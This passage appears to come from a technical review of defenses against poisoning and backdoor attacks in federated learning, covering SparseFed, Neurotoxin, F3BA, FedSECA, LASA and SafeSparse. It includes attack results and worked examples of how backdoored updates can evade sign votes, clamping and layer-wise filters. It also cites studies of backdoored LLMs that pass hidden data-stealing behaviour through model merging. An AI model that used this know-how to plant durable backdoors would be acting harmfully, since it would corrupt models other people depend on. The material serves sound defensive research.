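| Trimmed mean | 44.6% | 81.4% | 100% | training failed |
| Bulyan | 36.2% | 81.8% | 100% | training failed |
| SparseFed | 4.6% | 23% | 2.2% | 2.86% |

With no defense, 100 attackers among the 10,000 CIFAR-10 devices changed the labels of all 500 images, and ten attackers changed about 487. Bulyan did poorly partly because the attackers sent identical updates while the honest updates were far apart, which made the attackers look like the most typical clients.

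SparseFed was far better than the alternatives in this test, although the attack still succeeded on 23% of the chosen images on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 result is less certain, because an appendix to the same paper gives 25.6% for SparseFed with the same share of attackers. The way clients train may explain some of the difference, since the figure fell to 5.6% when clients sent single gradients instead of FedAvg updates.

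The cost in clean accuracy depends on k. These are the results on CIFAR-10 without attackers:

| Rule | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| No defense | 90.0% |
| Clipping alone | 88.0% |
| SparseFed, k = 50,000 | 87.0% |
| SparseFed, k = 5,000 | 83.2% |
| SparseFed, k = 1,000 | 79.8% |

Panda and colleagues claim that SparseFed lowers accuracy by no more than 1%. In this table, that is true only when k = 50,000 and the comparison is with clipping alone. They give their usual k for CIFAR-10 as 1,000 in one place and 5,000 in another, so the strong protection and the small loss of accuracy may come from different values of k.

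The SparseFed paper also tests a text backdoor on a model that predicts the next word in Reddit comments. The attacker took part in a single round late in training and scaled up its update to make the model complete "people in Athens are" with "rude". The backdoor took hold slightly faster under SparseFed than under clipping alone, but faded much faster after the attacker left.

### Do attackers need different coordinates?

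Panda and colleagues used an adaptive attack to test their central idea, that honest clients' most active coordinates are of little use to an attacker. They gave the attacker perfect knowledge of the k coordinates the server was about to change, which no real attacker would have, and confined the malicious updates to those coordinates. The attack did barely better than the ordinary one, which supports the idea.

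The test doesn't cover an attacker who changes coordinates that honest clients ignore. Clipping doesn't limit single coordinates, so an update concentrated in a few of them can change those coordinates more than many spread-out updates do. Suppose 98 honest clients send identical updates, each with a length of 5 spread evenly over 6.57 million coordinates. Together they move each coordinate of the average by about 0.0019. Two attackers who put the same length into 1,000 coordinates move each of those by about 0.0032, enough to fill the top 1,000. Honest updates are far less even than this, which is why top-k selection works, but the example shows that a few clients can get a coordinate selected if the others hardly change it.

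Such coordinates also help an attacker's backdoor last longer. Backdoors in federated learning usually fade after the attacker leaves, because honest clients keep training and overwrite the parameters that hold them. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022), which shares two authors with SparseFed, slows this fading by keeping the backdoor out of the few coordinates where honest updates are largest. It assumes an attacker who controls less than 1% of devices, takes part in a limited number of rounds, and can see how the shared model changed in the previous round, as any participant can.

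In these experiments, a backdoor's lifespan was the number of rounds after the attacker left until the backdoor worked on less than half of the test inputs. The server clipped updates in all of them.

| Task | Rounds with the attacker | Lifespan, ordinary backdoor | Lifespan, Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, first set of trigger phrases | 40 | 11 | 67 |
| Reddit, second set | 40 | 17 | 70 |
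| Reddit, third set | 40 | 18 | 54 |
| Reddit, single-word trigger | 80 | 32 | 122 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 116 | 279 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 943 | 1,723 |

The advantage was small on GPT-2, a much larger language model, where ordinary backdoors already lasted well.

Neurotoxin's results also support the idea behind SparseFed, but only up to a point. On Reddit, with 80 rounds of attack and the first set of phrases, an ordinary backdoor lasted 44 rounds. When the attack avoided the 5% of coordinates that honest clients change most, the backdoor lasted 197 rounds, but when it avoided the top 45%, the backdoor lasted only six. A backdoor can therefore do without the most active coordinates, but it still needs many of the moderately active ones.

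In principle, SparseFed should defend well against Neurotoxin, because the server changes only the largest coordinates and the attack avoids the coordinates that were largest in the previous round. When Zhang and colleagues tested the combination on Reddit, SparseFed weakened the attack but did not stop it, and Neurotoxin still made the backdoor more durable. This may be because small malicious changes can build up in the memory vector for many rounds, and few honest updates cancel them in coordinates that honest clients rarely change.

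### F3BA against SparseFed

Fang and Chen tested SparseFed against F3BA, with the same 20 clients and four attackers as in their other experiments. They set k to 10,000 for the small CIFAR-10 network and 400,000 for ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet.

| Round | ASR, CIFAR-10 | ASR, Tiny-ImageNet | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 76.75% | 9.64% | 44.70% | 1.75% |
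| 50 | 90.51% | 49.56% | 49.63% | 4.78% |
| 75 | 99.30% | 87.21% | 54.43% | 8.05% |
| 100 | 99.75% | 82.77% | 57.71% | 11.10% |

The backdoor succeeded on both datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet, the model learned the trigger long before the task. Its ASR was almost 50% when it classified fewer than 5% of ordinary images correctly. Its final accuracy was 11.10%, far below the 37.80% that FedAvg reached without an attack. Fang and Chen gave no attack-free accuracy for SparseFed, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the defense.

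Fang and Chen conjectured that sparsification can't exclude all the parameters involved in the backdoor because F3BA's changes are not necessarily small. This is plausible, since changes to the parameters that F3BA picks by default could reach the top k without first building up in memory. Fang and Chen did not report which of the altered coordinates the server actually applied, so the conjecture remains untested.

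SparseFed also faced a harder setting than the one its designers chose. One client in five was malicious instead of one in 50, so for the same clipping limit the attackers could contribute ten times as much to the average. The k of 400,000 was also less selective, letting through changes to more than 3% of ResNet-18's roughly 11 million parameters in each round, while Panda and colleagues' k of 1,000 let through changes to about 0.015% of their model's parameters. A smaller k might have slowed the backdoor, but on Tiny-ImageNet the model was already learning very slowly.

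## FedSECA and electing a sign from sparse updates

SparseFed's server averages all the updates before it picks coordinates. *FedSECA* (Benjamin, Asokan and colleagues, 2024) instead sparsifies each client's update separately and lets the clients vote on which way each parameter should move. It rejects outliers by removing the votes of clients that mostly disagree with the others.

FedSECA is designed for cross-silo federated learning, in which a few organizations, such as hospitals, train a model together and all take part in every round. Benjamin and colleagues assume that attackers know the aggregation rule and see every honest update, but that more than half of the clients are honest. The server doesn't need to know how many attackers there are. Benjamin and colleagues support the rule with experiments but give no proof.

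### The concordance ratio

The server first compares the signs of every pair of updates. For clients i and m, with d parameters in the model, the sign concordance is

ω(Δᵢ, Δₘ) = (1/d) Σⱼ sgn(Δᵢ[j]) · sgn(Δₘ[j])

It ranges from −1 to 1. Two updates that agree on 60% of the coordinates and disagree on 40% have a concordance of 0.2. The server then gives each of the n clients a concordance ratio:

ρᵢ = max[0, (1/n) Σₘ sgn(ω(Δᵢ, Δₘ))]

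In words, the server counts the clients that client i mostly agrees with, including client i itself, subtracts the number it mostly disagrees with, and divides by n. The server sets negative results to zero.

Suppose two of five clients are attackers who send the honest updates with their signs reversed. Counting itself, each honest client agrees with three clients and disagrees with two, so its ratio is 0.2. Each attacker agrees with two and disagrees with three, so its ratio is 0 and it has no vote. But if two honest clients also mostly disagree with each other because their data differ, both their ratios drop to 0, and the third honest client decides every coordinate alone.

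Benjamin and colleagues compare the signs of updates rather than use cosine similarity, the usual measure of whether two updates point the same way. A few large coordinates can dominate the cosine, so an attacker can match the honest clients on those and corrupt the rest. Sign concordance prevents this attack by giving every coordinate the same weight, but this also makes a change confined to a few coordinates almost undetectable.

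### One coordinate from start to finish

Suppose five clients send 0.9, 0.7, 0.1, −0.2 and −3.0 for one coordinate. The mean is −0.3, although the first four values average 0.375. The concordance ratios depend on more than one coordinate, so assume that the first four clients mostly agree with each other across the whole model and that the fifth disagrees with all of them. The first four then each have a ratio of (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6, and the fifth has 0.

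The server elects a sign for coordinate j by a weighted vote on the original updates:

s[j] = sgn(Σᵢ ρᵢ · sgn(Δᵢ[j]))

Here the sum is 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.6 − 0 = 1.2, so the elected sign is positive.

Next, the server limits large values in two steps. It clips each update to the median length τ of all the updates:

Δ̂ᵢ = Δᵢ · min(1, τ / ‖Δᵢ‖)

If the first four updates are equally long and the fifth is twice as long, clipping halves the fifth client's value to −1.5. An attacker could still put most of the permitted length into a few coordinates, so the server also clamps each coordinate to the median size μ[j] of the clipped values there:

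Δ̄ᵢ[j] = sgn(Δ̂ᵢ[j]) · min(μ[j], |Δ̂ᵢ[j]|)

The sizes are now 0.9, 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.5, with a median of 0.7. Clamping changes the first value to 0.7 and the last to −0.7.

The server then sparsifies each update, keeping only the coordinates where the client's original values were largest. In the main experiments it kept the top 10%. If the cutoff is 0.3 for every client, the third and fourth values become zero. Finally, the server averages the remaining values that match the elected sign.

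| Step | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Client 4 | Client 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value sent | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −3.0 |
| Weighted vote | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| After clipping | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −1.5 |
| After clamping | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| After sparsification | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Included in the average | 0.7 | 0.7 | no | no | no |

The result is 0.7. FedSECA has reversed the fifth client's effect, but the step is almost twice the honest clients' average of 0.375, because the rule leaves out honest values that are small or point the other way. The median would have given 0.1, and a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end would have given 0.2.

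An optional last step averages the result with the previous round's, weighting the two equally in the main experiments. This momentum keeps the model updating if honest clients disagree so much that every ratio falls to zero and the vote elects no sign.

Unlike these formulas, the pseudocode in the supplement to the published version, *FedSECA* (2025), clamps the original values instead of the clipped ones, so clipping affects only the limit μ[j]. The result is the same in this example.

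Unlike SparseFed, FedSECA keeps no memory of the values it drops. Benjamin and colleagues argue that malicious changes would build up in such a memory and eventually dominate it. They also argue that honest clients can recover what they lose because they take many training steps between rounds. In the earlier example, one attacker got a change through SparseFed by raising a coordinate that the honest clients left at zero. Clamping blocks this change because the median size at that coordinate is zero, so the attacker's value is reduced to zero. Clamping also erases the bird photographer's update, as the median does.

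### The debt to TIES-Merging

Benjamin and colleagues say that TIES-Merging inspired their vote. TIES-Merging combines models that were trained separately for different tasks, starting from the same pretrained model. It subtracts the starting parameters from each model's trained parameters, which gives a set of changes in the same form as a client update. It then trims the small changes, elects a sign for each parameter, and merges only the changes with that sign.

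The two methods differ mainly in who wins the vote. TIES-Merging weights each vote by the size of the change, which is reasonable when everyone is honest but lets an attacker win by sending a huge value. In the example, trimming with the same cutoff of 0.3 leaves 0.9, 0.7 and −3.0, which add up to −1.4, so the elected sign is negative. The merged value, before TIES-Merging's final scaling, is −3.0, ten times as far in the attacker's direction as the plain mean.

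FedSECA weights votes by the concordance ratio instead of by size. It also holds the vote before trimming, so small values count in the election but not in the average. To measure what the other changes add, Benjamin and colleagues tested a modified TIES-Merging in which every client has an equal vote. In the example, this version elects a positive sign by three votes to two and returns 0.8.

### Tests with two attackers

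Benjamin and colleagues ran their main tests on three image datasets, each with two malicious clients:

- CIFAR-10, with ResNet-18 trained from scratch by five clients. A Dirichlet distribution with parameter 1 determined the clients' mixes of classes.
- EuroSAT, satellite images of ten types of land use, with a pretrained network and seven clients that each held images from a different region.
- FedISIC, skin images in eight classes, with a pretrained network and six clients based on the hospitals and devices that produced the images.

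All three splits are non-IID, and the last two reflect real differences between places. Attackers made up 40%, 29% and 33% of the clients, respectively. Each client made one pass over its data per round, and training ran for 50 rounds on the first two datasets and 100 on FedISIC.

They used seven attacks:

- IPM (inner product manipulation) sends a reversed, slightly enlarged copy of the average honest update.
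- Fang, named after its first author, pushes every parameter against the direction in which honest clients are moving it.
- MinMax is an adaptive attack that also reverses signs and tunes its strength to the defense.
- Scaling sends the honest average multiplied by ten.
- ALIE ("A Little Is Enough") shifts many coordinates by amounts within the honest clients' normal spread.
- Mimic copies an honest client whose data are unusual, so that this client appears more typical than it is.
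- LabelFlip trains on systematically wrong labels.

The next tables report F1 scores averaged over the last five rounds. F1 combines the share of a class's images that the model finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are correct. It ranges from 0 to 1 and suits test sets with classes of uneven size. HuberLoss is a compromise between the mean and a multidimensional median, and FL-Detector checks whether each client's updates fit that client's own history.

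| Attack, CIFAR-10 | FedAvg | Krum | Trimmed mean | HuberLoss | FL-Detector | Modified TIES-Merging | FedSECA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| IPM | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| Fang | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| MinMax | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| Scaling | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
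| ALIE | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Mimic | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| LabelFlip | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

FedSECA's score never fell below 0.72, while each of the ten other robust rules collapsed under at least one attack. FedSECA scored highest against IPM, Fang and MinMax, but other rules did better against the other four attacks.

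The comparison puts some of the older rules at a disadvantage. With five or six clients, Krum's proof covers one attacker, not two. With two attackers among five clients, Krum scores each update by its distance to a single neighbor, which favors a pair of attackers who send similar updates. The trimmed mean dropped a fifth of the values at each end, which was less than the attackers' share on every dataset. The baselines did not include Bulyan, signSGD with majority vote, Robust Learning Rate (RLR) or SparseFed, so the tests don't show whether FedSECA improves on the most similar defenses.

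The results on the other datasets are more mixed. The averages in this table cover the seven attacks and the run without an attack.

| Dataset | FedAvg, no attack | FedSECA, no attack | FedSECA, worst attack | FedSECA, average | Best baseline, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.51 (HuberLoss) |
| EuroSAT | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.92 (FL-Detector) |
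| FedISIC | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.51 (HuberLoss) |

On the hospital data, FedSECA lowered the model's score by a third when nobody was attacking, which is a large loss for hospitals that mostly trust each other. Undefended FedAvg did better than FedSECA against four of the seven attacks (ALIE, IPM, LabelFlip and Mimic) but collapsed under the other three. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that the rule removes fine changes that the model needs to tell similar skin conditions apart. This fits how the rule treats rare knowledge, since a hospital with unusual patients can lose the vote on a coordinate, and even when it wins, the clamp limits its values to the typical size.

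FedSECA also scored higher on FedISIC under ALIE (0.64) than without an attack (0.51). The tables don't show the spread between runs, so small differences between rules may be noise.

In a separate test with 64 clients on CIFAR-10, training remained stable with 31 attackers (48%) and collapsed once attackers were the majority. The clients' data were IID, which matters a great deal when attackers are close to half of the clients. With 33 honest clients and 31 attackers who disagree with all of them, an honest client that agrees with every other honest client has a ratio of 2/64. If it mostly disagrees with one of them, its ratio drops to zero. Clients with non-IID data would probably lose their votes at a much lower share of attackers.

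Benjamin and colleagues also varied the number of clients, again with IID data but without attackers. FedSECA scored slightly lower than FedAvg with five clients (87.2 against 89.1, out of 100) but higher with 100 clients (63.0 against 57.0), which they attribute to its filtering of noisy updates. FedSECA compares every pair of clients, and the time this takes grows with the square of the number of clients. Combining updates for ResNet-18 on an ordinary processor took about 5 seconds with four clients, over seven minutes with 64 and more than two hours with 256, while FedAvg took 12 seconds with 256. The comparisons also require the server to see individual updates, so FedSECA doesn't work with ordinary secure aggregation.

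### Which steps stop which attacks

Benjamin and colleagues removed the parts of the rule one at a time on CIFAR-10 to find out what each contributes. They left MinMax out of this test.

| Version | ALIE | IPM | Fang | LabelFlip | Mimic | Scaling | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full FedSECA | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Equal votes, no concordance ratio | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
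| No vote at all | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| No sparsification | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| No clipping | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| No clamping | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| No clipping, clamping or sparsification | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.88 |

An equal vote did no better than no vote. If two of five clients are attackers and vote together, they need only one of the three honest clients to vote the same way, so an equal vote gives little protection. The concordance ratio makes the vote useful, but in this table it has a large effect only against IPM, where the attackers reverse the honest average and the ratio removes their votes.

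Clipping and clamping stop the Scaling attack, whose updates point in the right direction and so pass any vote. Benjamin and colleagues therefore argue that sparsification alone is not enough, and they criticize LASA, a sparsifying defense from the same year, for relying on it. Clipping, clamping and sparsification together also explain the drop in performance on clean data, since the version without them matches FedAvg's 0.88.

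ALIE is the most informative case for backdoors. In the supplement, which plots the concordance ratios during training, Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that ALIE evades detection by the ratio. They credit sparsification with stopping it, which agrees with the collapse to 0.02 when they removed that step. ALIE changes many coordinates by small amounts, and most of those changes fall outside the top 10%. An attack that evades the ratio but relies on larger changes to fewer coordinates would not have this weakness.

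### No backdoor tests

Benjamin and colleagues do not test FedSECA against backdoors in the paper or its supplement. They mention backdoors only as one of the threats that federated learning shares with other machine learning, and they define the attacker's goal as disrupting training until the model is useless. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a backdoor test of FedSECA.

Of the seven attacks, LabelFlip is the closest to a backdoor because its attackers train a model instead of calculating a harmful update. According to the supplement, most of a LabelFlip update follows the honest direction and stays close to the honest updates, while changes near the model's output layer do the damage. A backdoored update can look much the same. FedSECA scored 0.76 against LabelFlip on CIFAR-10, behind HuberLoss at 0.85, and removing the clipping, clamping and sparsification raised FedSECA's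 score to 0.85. But LabelFlip has no trigger, and it lowers F1 on ordinary images, whereas a backdoor barely affects that score.

Tests of model merging offer indirect evidence, since TIES-Merging shares FedSECA's sparsification and sign election. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) studied an attacker who contributes one backdoored model and can't control how it is merged with the others. Existing backdoor attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time, because merging scales down each model's changes, which removes the backdoor. An attack designed to survive this scaling succeeded more than 90% of the time against several merging methods. It could also affect tasks supplied by other contributors. In one illustration, a backdoored model trained on everyday objects causes the merged model to classify a speed limit sign with the trigger as a stop sign.

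*Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (2024) merged four backdoored models with two clean ones and found that TIES-Merging did unexpectedly badly, sometimes worse than methods without a sign election. The paper attributes this to TIES-Merging resolving conflicts between tasks without accounting for safety. Most of the merged models were backdoored, so this would have been a hard test for any vote.

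*Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* (2025) gave language models a different hidden behavior, the ability to steal private information. TIES-Merging strengthened this behavior in every model tested on three of the six datasets, and in most cases on the other three. Three simpler merging methods had less effect. The study suggests that more advanced merging passes on the original models' abilities more effectively, so a sign election meant to preserve what each model has learned can also preserve a backdoor.

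These results show that trimming small changes and electing signs does not reliably remove hidden behavior on its own. They don't transfer directly to FedSECA, because TIES-Merging lacks FedSECA's concordance ratio, clipping and clamping, and merges models once instead of over many rounds.

### An update that agrees with the majority

The attacks that FedSECA withstood have to disrupt learning as a whole, so they reverse or enlarge the honest direction, or disturb many coordinates. Each of these leaves a pattern that one of FedSECA's steps can detect, but most of a backdoored update can match the honest ones.

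The concordance ratio can hardly detect such an update because it uses only the sign of ω. Suppose that honest clients agree with each other on 60% of the coordinates, and that an attacker's update matches an honest one except at 1% of the coordinates, about the share that F3BA alters deliberately. In the worst case for the attacker, every altered sign turns an agreement into a disagreement. The update still agrees with each of the others on at least 59% of the coordinates, so its concordance with them falls from 0.2 to 0.18 and stays positive. The attacker therefore keeps the same ratio as an honest client, even though 1% of the coordinates in ResNet-18 is more than 100,000 parameters.

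When every client has the same ratio, the election becomes a plain majority vote. With two attackers and three honest clients, the attackers win a coordinate unless all three honest clients oppose them. If each honest client opposes them with probability 0.5, the attackers win 87.5% of the time, and if that probability rises to 0.8, they still win about 49% of the time. These figures assume independent votes, but they explain why a plain vote added so little in the ablation.

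The averaging step can then increase the attackers' influence. In the worked example, suppose the third client sends −0.1 instead of 0.1, and the fifth client mostly agrees with the others elsewhere and so has a full vote. The elected sign is now negative, by three votes to two. Sparsification removes −0.1 and −0.2, which leaves the fifth client's clamped value of −0.7 as the only one with the elected sign. The server applies −0.7, whereas FedAvg would have applied the plain mean of all five values, −0.34. FedSECA moves the parameter about twice as far in the attacker's direction because it averages over only the remaining clients.

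Clamping limits the damage because no client can move a coordinate by more than the median size of the clipped values there. A backdoor that needs large changes to coordinates that honest clients hardly touch would therefore grow slowly, and momentum slows sudden changes further. But the limit applies to each round separately, so small steps in the same direction still add up. F3BA got past Bulyan in this way. *BackFed* found that the median and the trimmed mean can't effectively stop backdoor attackers who take part in several rounds.

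FedSECA's clamp, vote and sparsification may together resist backdoors better than any of these older rules, particularly when attackers are few and honest clients agree on the coordinates that matter. Only a backdoor test with an attacker who knows about the concordance ratio could settle this, since one attack in the published tests already passes that check.

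## LASA, SafeSparse and filtering sparse updates

FedSECA compares signs across the whole model, so it can miss a change confined to one part of the network. *Achieving Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via Layer-Adaptive Sparsified Model Aggregation* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2024) presents LASA, which checks each layer separately. The server can then drop a client's contribution to one layer and keep the rest.

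Suppose an update has length 10, and one of its layers has length 1. If an attacker doubles that layer, the length of the whole update rises only to about 10.15, which is easy to miss. Measuring each layer separately makes the change much easier to notice.

### Two tests for each layer

LASA's server first sparsifies each client update separately, keeping the k coordinates with the largest absolute values. In the main experiments it dropped only the smallest 30%, whereas FedSECA dropped 90%. The server then calculates two numbers for each client in each layer. One is the length of the sparsified layer x. The other describes its direction, and Xu and colleagues call it positive direction purity:

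ρ = ½ · (1 + Σⱼ sgn(xⱼ) / Σⱼ |sgn(xⱼ)|)

A layer's purity is the share of its remaining coordinates that are positive. A layer with 60 positive values and 40 negative ones has a purity of 0.6.

The server compares each number with those of the other clients:

z = (value − median) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation across clients. The server keeps a client's layer if |z| is at most λₘ for length and at most λ_d for purity, then averages the layers it keeps. Both limits were 1 on the CIFAR datasets. On the other datasets, the length limit was 2 and the purity limit was 1 or 1.5.

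For example, suppose five clients' versions of a layer have lengths 2.0, 2.2, 1.9, 2.1 and 6.0. The median is 2.1 and σ is about 1.58, so the last client scores about 2.5 and the others score within 0.13 of zero. If the limit is 2, the server drops the last client from this layer.

An extreme value also raises σ, which limits its own score. If a quarter of the clients send updates of the same extreme length and the honest clients barely differ, the attackers score about 2.3 however extreme that length is, so a limit of 4 would never reject them. This fits an experiment on FEMNIST in which the attackers added large random noise to their updates. When Xu and colleagues raised the length limit from 2 to 4, accuracy fell from 84.0% to 69.4%.

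The purity test counts positive signs without checking their positions. An attacker who reverses every sign leaves the update's length unchanged and turns a purity of ρ into 1 − ρ. If about half of the signs in honest updates are positive, neither test detects the reversal. Sign reversal reduced LASA's accuracy more than any other attack on all six datasets in the study, though never by more than three points.

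### What the proof guarantees

Xu and colleagues call an aggregation rule κ-robust if the expected squared distance between its output and the honest clients' average is at most κ. With n clients, of which f < n/2 are malicious, they derive

κ = 2cₖ · (1 + f/(n − 2f)) · (2ν + ζ + 2M² + 2C²) + bₖC²

- ν is the average variance of the honest clients' gradient estimates, and ζ limits how much their true gradients differ. Non-IID data therefore weaken the guarantee but don't invalidate it.
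- C is the maximum length of an honest update. M is the maximum length of a malicious one, which the length test helps to limit.
- cₖ is the largest share of an update's squared length that sparsification can keep, and bₖ is the largest share it can remove.

The proof also assumes that losses are smooth, gradient estimates are unbiased, the learning rate is small enough, and at least n/2 − f clients pass both tests in every layer.

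Xu and colleagues argue that sparsification strengthens the guarantee by lowering cₖ, but the effect is small at their setting. If an update's values followed a bell curve, the smallest 30%, which sparsification removes, would hold about 1.5% of its squared length, so cₖ would be about 0.985.

The guarantee also ensures no more accuracy than a server would achieve by ignoring every client and always outputting zero. No honest update is longer than C, so their average isn't either, and that server's squared error would be at most C². The formula for κ is never below C², because cₖ and bₖ add up to at least one. The convergence theorem for training with LASA includes κ in its error, so it has the same weakness.

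### Results against eight attacks

The evidence for LASA comes from experiments with eight attacks, none of which was a backdoor. A quarter of all clients were malicious, and the server sampled 25 or 100 clients per round. The attackers sent random updates, added noise, reversed signs, or used one of five stronger attacks, including ALIE, MinMax and ByzMean. In ByzMean, some malicious clients steer the plain average to a value that the others have chosen.

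The strongest competitor was SignGuard, which filters whole updates by size and clusters them by direction. The table gives accuracy in percent, with averages over the eight attacks in the last four columns. The published averages for FEMNIST and Shakespeare (predicting the next character in the plays) don't match the individual results, so the table uses recalculated ones.

| Dataset | FedAvg, no attack | LASA, no attack | FedAvg, attacked | SparseFed, attacked | SignGuard, attacked | LASA, attacked |
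|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, IID | 86.3 | 87.6 | 52.1 | 52.1 | 87.4 | 87.7 |
| CIFAR-10, IID | 89.7 | 89.0 | 53.1 | 53.7 | 85.7 | 88.6 |
| CIFAR-100, IID | 66.0 | 65.5 | 28.2 | 28.2 | 61.2 | 63.6 |
| FEMNIST, non-IID | 84.3 | 83.7 | 50.1 | 50.2 | 82.9 | 83.7 |
| Shakespeare, non-IID | 63.7 | 65.1 | 50.2 | 50.2 | 63.5 | 65.2 |

LASA lost almost no accuracy without an attack and little under one. But Xu and colleagues report the best accuracy that each run reached, so a collapse later in training would not show. SparseFed also performed almost exactly like FedAvg, even against random updates so long that clipping should have shortened them, so its settings were probably too loose for a fair comparison.

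More uneven data hurt every defense. On CIFAR-10 under ByzMean, LASA's accuracy fell from 84.3% at a Dirichlet parameter of 1.0 to 56.0% at 0.1, while SignGuard's fell from 83.3% to 51.9%. Without an attack-free result at 0.1, it is unclear how much of the loss comes from the data rather than the attack.

Sparsification, the step LASA is named for, contributed very little. Over three attacks on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, the length and purity tests together averaged 86.16% without sparsification and 86.29% with it. Sparsification alone averaged 71.40%. The two tests complement each other. On FEMNIST, the length test alone reached only 40% under MinMax, while the purity test alone reached 68% against noise. Contrary to Benjamin and colleagues' criticism, these layer tests seem to provide nearly all of LASA's protection.

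A backdoor could pass both tests. If it changes 1% of the signs in a layer, the purity moves by at most 0.01, and the attacker can scale that layer's update down to a normal length. LASA may be better at catching attacks that concentrate on a few critical layers, since it tests each layer separately. It is less likely to catch them if honest clients also differ widely in those layers, because a larger σ makes both tests more lenient.

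### When clients send different coordinates

LASA, like SparseFed, saves no upload bandwidth. To save bandwidth, clients have to choose which coordinates to send. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparsification Under Siege* that having clients choose creates weaknesses that older defenses weren't built for.

Sparsification makes distances between updates misleading. Suppose two honest clients compute similar updates to four coordinates, but each sends only its two largest values, and the server treats the missing values as zero. If the clients send different coordinates, their updates can be farther from each other than from an attacker's update made of small values with the wrong sign.

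| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest client A, before sparsification | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Honest client B, before sparsification | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| A sends | 1.2 | 1.1 | – | – |
| B sends | – | – | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Attacker sends | −0.3 | −0.3 | – | – |

The distance between A and B is 0.45 before sparsification and 2.30 afterwards. The attacker is 2.05 from A and 1.68 from B, so it is closer to each honest client than they are to each other. A rule like Krum would therefore treat the attacker as the most typical client.

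LASA's tests would reject the attacker here. A and B have equal lengths and only positive values, while the attacker's update is about a quarter as long and has no positive values. These tests don't compare updates coordinate by coordinate, so different masks don't distort their results in the same way.

The other weakness is that few clients vote on some coordinates. Suppose four of 20 clients are malicious. If every client sends a value for a coordinate, the attackers have a fifth of the votes. If only the attackers and two honest clients send one, the attackers have four of the six votes and decide the coordinate's sign.

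The server's averaging method then determines how far the parameter moves. Suppose the two honest clients send +1 and the four attackers send −1. Dividing the total by all 20 clients gives −0.10, but dividing by the six that sent a value gives −0.33. Dividing by only the clients that sent a value keeps rarely chosen parameters from changing too slowly, but it also gives each attacker more weight.

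Jin and colleagues express this as a bound on the squared distance D between the poisoned model and the one that honest clients would have produced:

D ≤ ε² · Σₚ fₚ²

Here p is a pack, a small group of parameters that clients send or omit together. fₚ is the malicious share of the clients that sent it, and ε limits how far a malicious value can lie from the honest average. With 100 packs and a malicious share of 20% in each, the sum is 4. If the attackers instead send only ten packs and make up 80% of the clients sending each one, the sum rises to 6.4. The theorem limits only the average deviation to ε, but its proof requires every malicious value to stay within ε.

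### SafeSparse compares masks and signs

Jin and colleagues proposed SafeSparse, which they called FLARE in earlier versions of the paper, to address both weaknesses. Each client sends its chosen packs and a mask that shows which ones it chose. The server measures how much two masks overlap by dividing the number of packs both clients chose by the number that either chose:

J(Mᵢ, Mⱼ) = |Mᵢ ∩ Mⱼ| / |Mᵢ ∪ Mⱼ|

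A client's score is its average overlap with all the others. The server drops clients that score below β · (highest score + lowest score)/2, where β is 0.6 by default.

In the example with three clients, A and the attacker chose the same coordinates, so each scores 0.5. B shares no coordinates with either and scores 0. The threshold is 0.15, so the server drops B, an honest client, and keeps the attacker. Masks in a larger group would usually overlap more, but an honest client with unusual data could still be dropped.

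The server then compares the signs of each pair of remaining clients' updates on the coordinates that both clients sent. Their similarity is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of shared coordinates. DBSCAN, a standard clustering method, finds dense groups of clients with similar signs. SafeSparse excludes the clients in these groups and averages the updates from the rest.

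This is the reverse of ordinary outlier rejection. It assumes that colluding attackers resemble each other more than honest clients do. In one example with non-IID CIFAR-10 data, the updates from eight attackers had much more similar signs than those from the 12 honest clients. The assumption is less safe when honest clients have similar data or when attackers deliberately vary their updates.

SafeSparse also needs enough attackers to form a group. The minimum group size is a share γ of all clients, which at the default of 0.2 is four clients out of 20. Three attackers would be too few to form a group by themselves, so SafeSparse might keep them. The smallest attacking group in the published tests had four members.

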